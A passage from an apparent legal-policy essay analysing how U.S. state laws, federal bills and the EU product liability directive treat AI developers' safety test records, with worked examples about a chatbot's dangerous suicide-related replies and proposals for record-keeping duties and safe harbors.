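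An adverse inference may still cost a developer less than a damaging document. Suppose a family claims $10 million. With no records, the developer faces an adverse inference and a 90 percent chance of losing, so its expected cost is $9 million. With a full record, it has an 80 percent chance of losing, because the record shows some care. But if it loses, there is a 25 percent chance that the jury will treat the record as proof of conscious disregard and add $20 million in punitive damages. Its expected cost is then $12 million. Keeping the record is cheaper only if the chance of punitive damages after a loss is below about 6 percent.

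Punitive awards are rare, so many developers would be on the safe side of that line. The developers with the worst results might not be, and their records matter most for safety. A fixed fine for failing to keep records would help if it were larger than the $3 million difference in this example.

The model bill would also cover harm from models that developers released before the bill took effect. A judge might therefore have to decide whether to draw an inference against a developer for lacking records that nobody had required it to keep. The judge could decline, because the bill uses the word "may".

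### The European directive and an empty file

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness.

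A safer alternative matters less under the European Union's directive than in the United States. Under Article 7, a product is not defective solely because a better one is or later becomes available. According to the directive's recitals, which set out its reasons, this rule is partly meant to encourage innovation, and supplying an update does not in itself make the earlier version defective. A company can therefore improve its product with less fear that the old version will be found defective as a result.

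Suppose the chatbot developer releases its less cautious version in Europe in January 2027 without comparing it with anything. A user dies that autumn after weeks of conversation with it, and the family sues.

The family has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. They submit the saved conversations, which include several dangerous replies. That is probably enough to make the claim plausible, so the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The family asks for every safety test, and the developer truthfully replies that it has none.

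If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by the court, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes tests the developer never ran. According to the recitals, a court can make a defendant create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. The developer might have to assemble its logs of similar conversations, but a court could hardly use this power to order a new experiment. The presumption therefore doesn't, by itself, penalise a developer for having no test records.

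A court would also presume the chatbot defective if the family showed that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. However, the EU has postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Those duties would come too late for this chatbot, even if it counted as high-risk.

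The family's best option is a third presumption. It applies if proving the defect or causal link would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show the difficulty. The saved conversations and an expert's tests might be enough. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption, but would have no pre-release tests to offer.

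The company's last defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was too limited to reveal it. According to the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company itself knew. Since simulated conversations would have revealed the dangerous replies, the defence would almost certainly fail. Member states can also keep existing laws that deny this defence, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of products.

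The family would therefore have a good chance of winning, but the empty file would still have helped the developer. The family could have used the six pages to show directly how often the chatbot gave dangerous replies. Instead, they need an expert and a judge who accepts that the case is excessively difficult.

A European developer has less to fear from what such a file shows about its managers, because the directive provides compensation but no punitive damages, and proof that they knew of the danger would not increase the award. The family could bring a separate claim under national law if it allowed more. But courts in many European countries have had little power to order the disclosure that is routine in American discovery. In those countries, the new disclosure rule makes internal tests more useful to plaintiffs than before, and lawyers may start advising developers to write less,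 as American lawyers do. It is too early to know whether they will, because the rule has not yet applied to any product.

Some European politicians want to go further. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by carelessness with AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules in October 2026.

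### What California and New York require developers to record

Two American states require developers to publish information about their safety work whether or not anyone sues. California's law, SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must also describe the role of any outside evaluators. The developer must also write, publish and follow a general framework for managing these risks.

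The law covers fewer tests than this may suggest. As *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the AI. Applied to a few kinds of record, the duty to publish works roughly like this:

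| Test record | Does SB 53 require publication? |
|---|---|
| Red-team results on biological weapons | A summary, if the tests are part of a catastrophic-risk assessment |
| An ablation of a training method meant to prevent such misuse | Only as far as a summary of the assessment covers it |
| The comparison of two chatbots' replies about suicide | No |
| Logs of individual prompts and replies | No |

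Assessments of models that a developer uses only internally are less visible, because the California Legislature required large developers to send summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential channel. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, and legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower amount is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

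They also exempted a developer's false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never tested for a danger could more easily claim that it honestly believed there was none. The reasonableness requirement limits this advantage, as constructive knowledge does in negligence.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which gives the developer a reason to run any test it promised there. But the developer writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer could remove the promise before the developer had to run the test.

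The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had its own safety and documentation duties, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an overhauled version that closely follows California's law, with a few important differences (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and keeps several of the original provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the final text is so close to California's, it probably covers much the same test records and also leaves out the chatbot comparison.

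New York may become stricter through regulation. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department regularly inspected developers' files, it might encourage record-keeping, as bank examiners did among lenders. The firm also warns that both states' laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

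The laws and bills would treat the first two of the four behaviours in these ways:

| Law or bill | Developer did not test | Developer tested but kept no record |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The claimant must find an alternative elsewhere | The same, unless witnesses remember the test |
| Model bill | The lack of testing is evidence of a defect | The court may assume the missing records were unfavourable |
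| EU directive | Ignorance is no defence, but an empty file creates no presumption | The same, unless the developer withholds surviving evidence |
| SB 53 | A violation if the published framework promised the test | The developer would struggle to publish an accurate summary |
| RAISE Act | Probably similar to SB 53 | Probably similar, unless New York's regulator requires more |

### The case for compulsory records

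Casper and colleagues argue for going well beyond summaries. They say uncertainty about the dangers of AI can be a reason to delay rules about what developers may do with it, but is a reason to hurry with rules about how developers do their work, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Nine of their 15 proposals would require developers to document something, such as internal risk assessments, independent assessments or monitoring after release.

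Another proposal would give regulators those documents in full and the public redacted versions. A further one would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers. Casper and colleagues reviewed the EU and six countries in February 2025 and found none that gave courts this power.

The argument is that developers benefit from keeping no records only while this is legal and goes unnoticed. If every developer must write a risk assessment, a developer without one has already broken the law, and its lawyers can no longer call keeping no records the safe choice. If courts can compare developers, one that does little testing looks careless next to its competitors. Casper and colleagues expect this to start a race to improve safety practices.

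They acknowledge the objection that compulsory records could increase liability, but answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people that it should. That is a good reason for the public to want the records, but it also confirms what developers fear, so they would still have a reason to make the records as harmless to themselves as they could.

A developer could comply by writing very little. In the chatbot example, it might report that it had "evaluated responses to self-harm in simulated conversations and judged the remaining risk acceptable". This would be true, but it would omit that the chatbot gave 90 dangerous replies and that the company had built a version that gave 20. Casper and colleagues include the two scrutiny proposals partly to prevent such perfunctory documents, and they warn that companies selectively reveal flattering facts when disclosure is voluntary.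 Compulsory records can have the same fault, as they did when lenders produced "defensive documentation" for regulators.

Courts might not fix this by comparing developers. If every company writes formulaic reports, a formulaic report looks normal. A developer that tested thoroughly and found 12 dangers might look worse than a competitor that tested briefly and found two. Courts would have to compare how thoroughly each developer tested, which a thin report may not show.

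A duty to record tests could also discourage testing if the law doesn't require a minimum amount of it. A developer that chooses its own tests but must document each one can reduce its legal risk by running fewer. The worked example showed a similar effect when software logs every test. The law would need to specify some of the tests as well as the paperwork, and require figures and the alternatives the developer rejected. The model bill comes closest, since it lists the kinds of testing a court should expect, but it doesn't mention rejected alternatives.

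Outside assessors could make it harder for developers to keep thin records, because they can ask for the results behind a summary. According to Steptoe's summary of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, large developers would undergo an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed assessor to report at least every six months on how they handle catastrophic risks. But the bill would stop states from adding their own transparency duties on those risks, and because it focuses on catastrophes, the assessor's job would not cover the comparison of two chatbots.

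## Safe harbors proposed for AI developers who test

A safe harbor spares a party liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as testing its product. Compulsory records, by contrast, make it risky for a developer to have no test results. A safe harbor can protect a developer from liability, a test record from use in court, or an outside tester from legal action. The main AI bills protect the developer, but only protecting the record directly addresses the fear of recording tests.

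### Violations that red-teaming reveals

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has the broadest defence. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. It doesn't have to fix the violation, so the Act, read literally, would let it leave the system running and pay nothing. A judge might not accept that reading, because the same section sets penalties of up to $40,000 a day for a continued violation.

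The defence will rarely matter, because most of the Act's prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system with the aim of encouraging suicide, but a company with that aim would already know it without red-teaming. The defence might help if one employee had secretly trained a hiring model to reject women and the company's testers found out. The hypothetical chatbot developer never meant to encourage suicide, so it hasn't broken this rule and doesn't need the defence.

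The defence also would not help the developer against the user's family, because it applies only to cases brought under the chapter, and only the state attorney general can bring those. The chapter took effect in Texas on January 1, 2026. A company that relies on the defence has to show that testing revealed the violation, so it has a reason to keep a dated report. But an injured person could then obtain that report through discovery.

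The Colorado General Assembly was more careful in *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), which covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or a job. A developer had a defence if it discovered a violation through red-teaming, user feedback or an internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework. A company that found a less discriminatory credit model but kept selling the worse one would have had no defence, assuming its choice broke the law at all.

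Requiring a cure avoids the problem in the Texas law but mostly helps the developers that need help least. Once a developer has adopted a safer version, its main remaining risk is a claim about earlier harm. Colorado's defence could have been valuable against such claims if it had covered private lawsuits, but it too applied only to cases brought by the attorney general.

IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gave the Colorado AI Act's start date as June 30, 2026. But Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, still pending in May, delays it.

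The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no defence for red-teaming. But developers have less need for one, because legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, though it can lose that chance if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

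Developers must also tell the businesses that use their systems about "known" risks and limitations. This duty and the exception for knowing violations both depend on actual knowledge, so a developer that doesn't test has less to disclose and is less likely to lose its 60 days. The advantage of not testing is probably small, because a bank would be suspicious of a credit model whose seller listed no limitations.

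### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Other bills would have protected developers from lawsuits by injured people. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would give a developer immunity when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional uses its AI to serve a client, according to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

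Suppose a radiology model misses 60 tumours in 2,000 scans, and its developer sells it despite having built a slower version that misses 40. The model card would have to cover performance and known limitations, so doctors would learn about the 60 missed tumours but probably not about the slower version. The developer would keep its immunity unless a court found its choice reckless or worse, under the exceptions listed in Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*.

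The developer would also have to update its documents within 30 days of identifying a significant failure. A developer that never looked for failures might never have to update them for this reason. The RISE Act was still in committee in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

California's SB 813 originally offered immunity too. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a developer could not be sued for harm from an AI model certified by a private organisation that the attorney general had designated. By May 2025, legislators had reduced the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). Plaintiffs could rebut the presumption with evidence.

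The change from immunity to a rebuttable presumption was fairer to injured people, but it gave developers more reason not to keep records. Under immunity, a certified developer could reject a safer version and write down exactly why, because nobody could sue over the choice. Under the presumption, the chatbot user's family could sue but would have to prove carelessness, and the engineer's six pages might be their best proof. Without such a record, the developer might win on the presumption alone.

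SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By then its title was "Independent verification organizations". MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety and mentions no protection from lawsuits. Legislators may therefore have kept the outside assessments and dropped the legal protection for developers who pass them. A developer could probably still cite a good assessment to a jury as evidence of care.

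### The Illinois bill and the return of actual knowledge

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) concerned only critical harms, which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

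A developer that did not cause such a disaster intentionally or recklessly would not be liable for it if the developer had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report summarising its assessments. Instead of meeting these conditions, a developer that already had a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

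The exception for recklessness could discourage testing. If every figure in the worked example is ten times larger, the possible harm reaches the bill's $1 billion threshold. Suppose that under ordinary negligence law, a court would have a 50% chance of holding the developer responsible for an alternative it had missed. Not testing would then cost the developer $10 million on average and testing would cost $7 million, so it would test. Under the Illinois shield, a developer that had not tested would not have made a reckless choice, so it would expect to pay nothing. Testing would still cost $7 million, because a developer that found the alternative would have to buy it or risk being called reckless, so the developer would choose not to test.

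The bill's conditions would prevent this only if they required the test. The protocol had to include only a high-level summary of the testing procedures, which the developer chose. The developer also had to explain how it judged the effectiveness of its safeguards. That might lead to useful ablations of measures it had adopted, but it had no duty to describe the ones it had rejected. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it reasonably foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

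OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 set a very low bar. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people the group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)). The poll question left out the bill's conditions, so the result is weak evidence of opinion on the bill itself.

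SB 3444 stalled on May 22, 2026, when the state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Six weeks later, Illinois adopted a different law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That law also has a safe harbor, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as a way for developers to rely on a matching federal standard. The safe harbor does not shield developers from lawsuits by injured people.

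The laws and bills differ in how they would treat a developer that found a safer option and rejected it:

| Measure | Trigger | Main condition | Would that developer be protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law | The attorney general sues over a violation | Testing revealed the violation | Apparently, but only from state penalties |
| Colorado's 2024 law | The attorney general sues over a violation | The developer cured the violation and followed a risk framework | No, if its choice broke the law |
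| Colorado's 2026 law | The attorney general gives notice of a violation | The developer cures it within 60 days | No, if its choice left a violation in place |
| RISE Act | A professional's use of the AI leads to harm | The developer published a model card and specification | Yes, unless it was reckless or worse |
| SB 813, first version | A certified AI system causes harm | The certification | Yes, as long as the AI stayed certified |
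| SB 3444 | A critical harm occurs | The developer published the two documents and followed its protocol | Yes, unless it was reckless or worse |

### What immunity would buy

Supporters of conditional immunity propose giving developers more predictable legal risks in exchange for information disclosed to outsiders. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity", because developers would have to disclose their specifications so that professionals could choose their tools well. This argument is reasonable for a hospital that can compare several radiology models before buying one, but weaker for the patient, who never chose the model and would lose the right to sue its developer.

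Critics answer that companies would gain immunity through paperwork. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a federal report on AI accountability, quotes a warning from The Future Society, a nonprofit, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability. SB 3444 was open to the same criticism because a developer could satisfy it by following a modest protocol of its own.

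Immunity would also weaken the pressure to adopt the safer option. In the original worked example, a $1 million alternative prevented $3 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer could get complete immunity by publishing documents that cost $0.1 million to prepare. Adopting the alternative would then not reduce its liability, so it would reject the alternative unless it feared losing customers. Complete immunity would make it safe to keep full records, including a record of this decision, but would remove much of the developer's reason to act on them.

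The NTIA report mentions that the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy recommended creating safe harbors alongside new liability rules for software. Careless companies would then face more liability than before, while careful ones could avoid it. A bill that offers only the safe harbor rewards developers who qualify without increasing the pressure on those who choose not to.

### Protecting the test record

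Lawmakers have done much less to protect the test record itself. Colorado's 2024 law gave limited protection to the risk assessments and related records that the attorney general could demand from a company using a high-risk system. Handing them over would not waive any privilege the company already had, and the public could not obtain them through an open-records request. But neither rule would have stopped a plaintiff from obtaining an engineer's ordinary comparison of two models.

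BillTrack50 (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would similarly have exempted information about safety incidents and catastrophic-risk assessments from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption would have stopped journalists from getting the information from a state agency, but would not have stopped plaintiffs from getting it from the developer. The NTIA report suggests that a safe harbor could help companies share safety information with each other, but it doesn't explain how the safe harbor would work or whether plaintiffs could use the shared information.

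A limited privilege for AI safety tests could combine parts of these schemes. In the chatbot example, the developer would register the comparison with a regulator before running it and send the regulator the engineer's whole report afterwards. The user's family could obtain the facts, including the prompts, the 20 and 90 dangerous replies, the 8 percent loss of use and the names of the managers who saw the results. The developer could withhold from the family any recommendations and the engineer's opinions, such as a remark that the less cautious version was "an accident waiting to happen".

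That protection would end if the developer ignored a serious finding. The developer might have 90 days to adopt the cautious version, reduce the danger in another way or give the regulator detailed reasons for doing neither. If it missed the deadline, the family could obtain the whole report. The lenders' self-test privilege also depends on the lender correcting the problems it finds, but it doesn't cover a comparison made partly to choose a product. A privilege for AI developers would help with ablations only if it covered such comparisons.

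The hardest question is what counts as ignoring a finding. If any written explanation were enough, developers would send the regulator a standard paragraph and keep their protection. If a judge decided after a death whether the explanation was good enough, the developer would again risk being judged in hindsight. A regulator could reduce both problems by accepting or rejecting the explanation before anyone was hurt, but it would need the authority to demand more work and staff who could understand the test.

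Even a well-run privilege of this kind might not change much. In the worked example, a 10 percent chance that a jury would misread the record added $0.8 million to the developer's expected costs, while the record saved the next team only $0.2 million. If withholding the engineer's opinions reduced that chance to 6 percent, the record would still add $0.48 million. The chance would have to fall below 2.5 percent before the next team's savings alone justified keeping the record, and a jury that saw the 20 and the 90 might misread them even without the engineer's opinions.

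Withholding the numbers as well would reassure developers more, but it would weaken injured people's cases much more. The NTIA report notes that people harmed by AI already struggle to prove what happened, and that some never learn an AI system was involved. The chatbot user's family at least has the saved conversations, but without the comparison they would have to rely on an expert's tests. Under the narrower privilege, they would keep most of their proof that the design was defective but might lose some evidence for punitive damages.

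Hospitals' experience suggests that a privilege also wouldn't make anyone run a test. Legislators could require some tests and offer the privilege for the analysis of those tests. Developers would then have less reason to leave details out of their reports on the required tests.

### Protecting outside testers

Researchers who test a company's AI without its permission may break its terms of use or even laws against hacking. According to the NTIA report, several people who responded to its request for comments wanted a safe harbor for researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith. Some respondents doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harm their systems cause.

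Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing. The safe harbors would protect only auditors who followed established best practices, and would be designed to leave no gap in liability. Those auditors could then report unwelcome findings with less fear of a lawsuit.

Outside testers can also have legal reasons not to keep a record. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including some run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three let people report anonymously, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess for any reason. A tester who finds that a model produces such images may therefore commit a crime by saving them as evidence.

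These protections cover outside researchers but leave the developer's own files open to discovery in a lawsuit. They could still reduce what a developer gains by not testing, because once a researcher reports that a chatbot gives dangerous replies about suicide, the company has been warned, whether or not it ever tested for them. But researchers can usually test only the version the public uses, so they would not learn that the company had built a more cautious one.

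An auditor with access to internal documents might discover it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company makes decisions, interview its staff and examine risks including the facilitation of self-harm. Such an auditor could ask for the engineer's six pages. A safe harbor would protect the auditor who criticised them, but the family could still obtain the pages and perhaps the auditor's full report. A developer that feared lawsuits would have reason to agree only to a narrow audit, unless the law set the scope.
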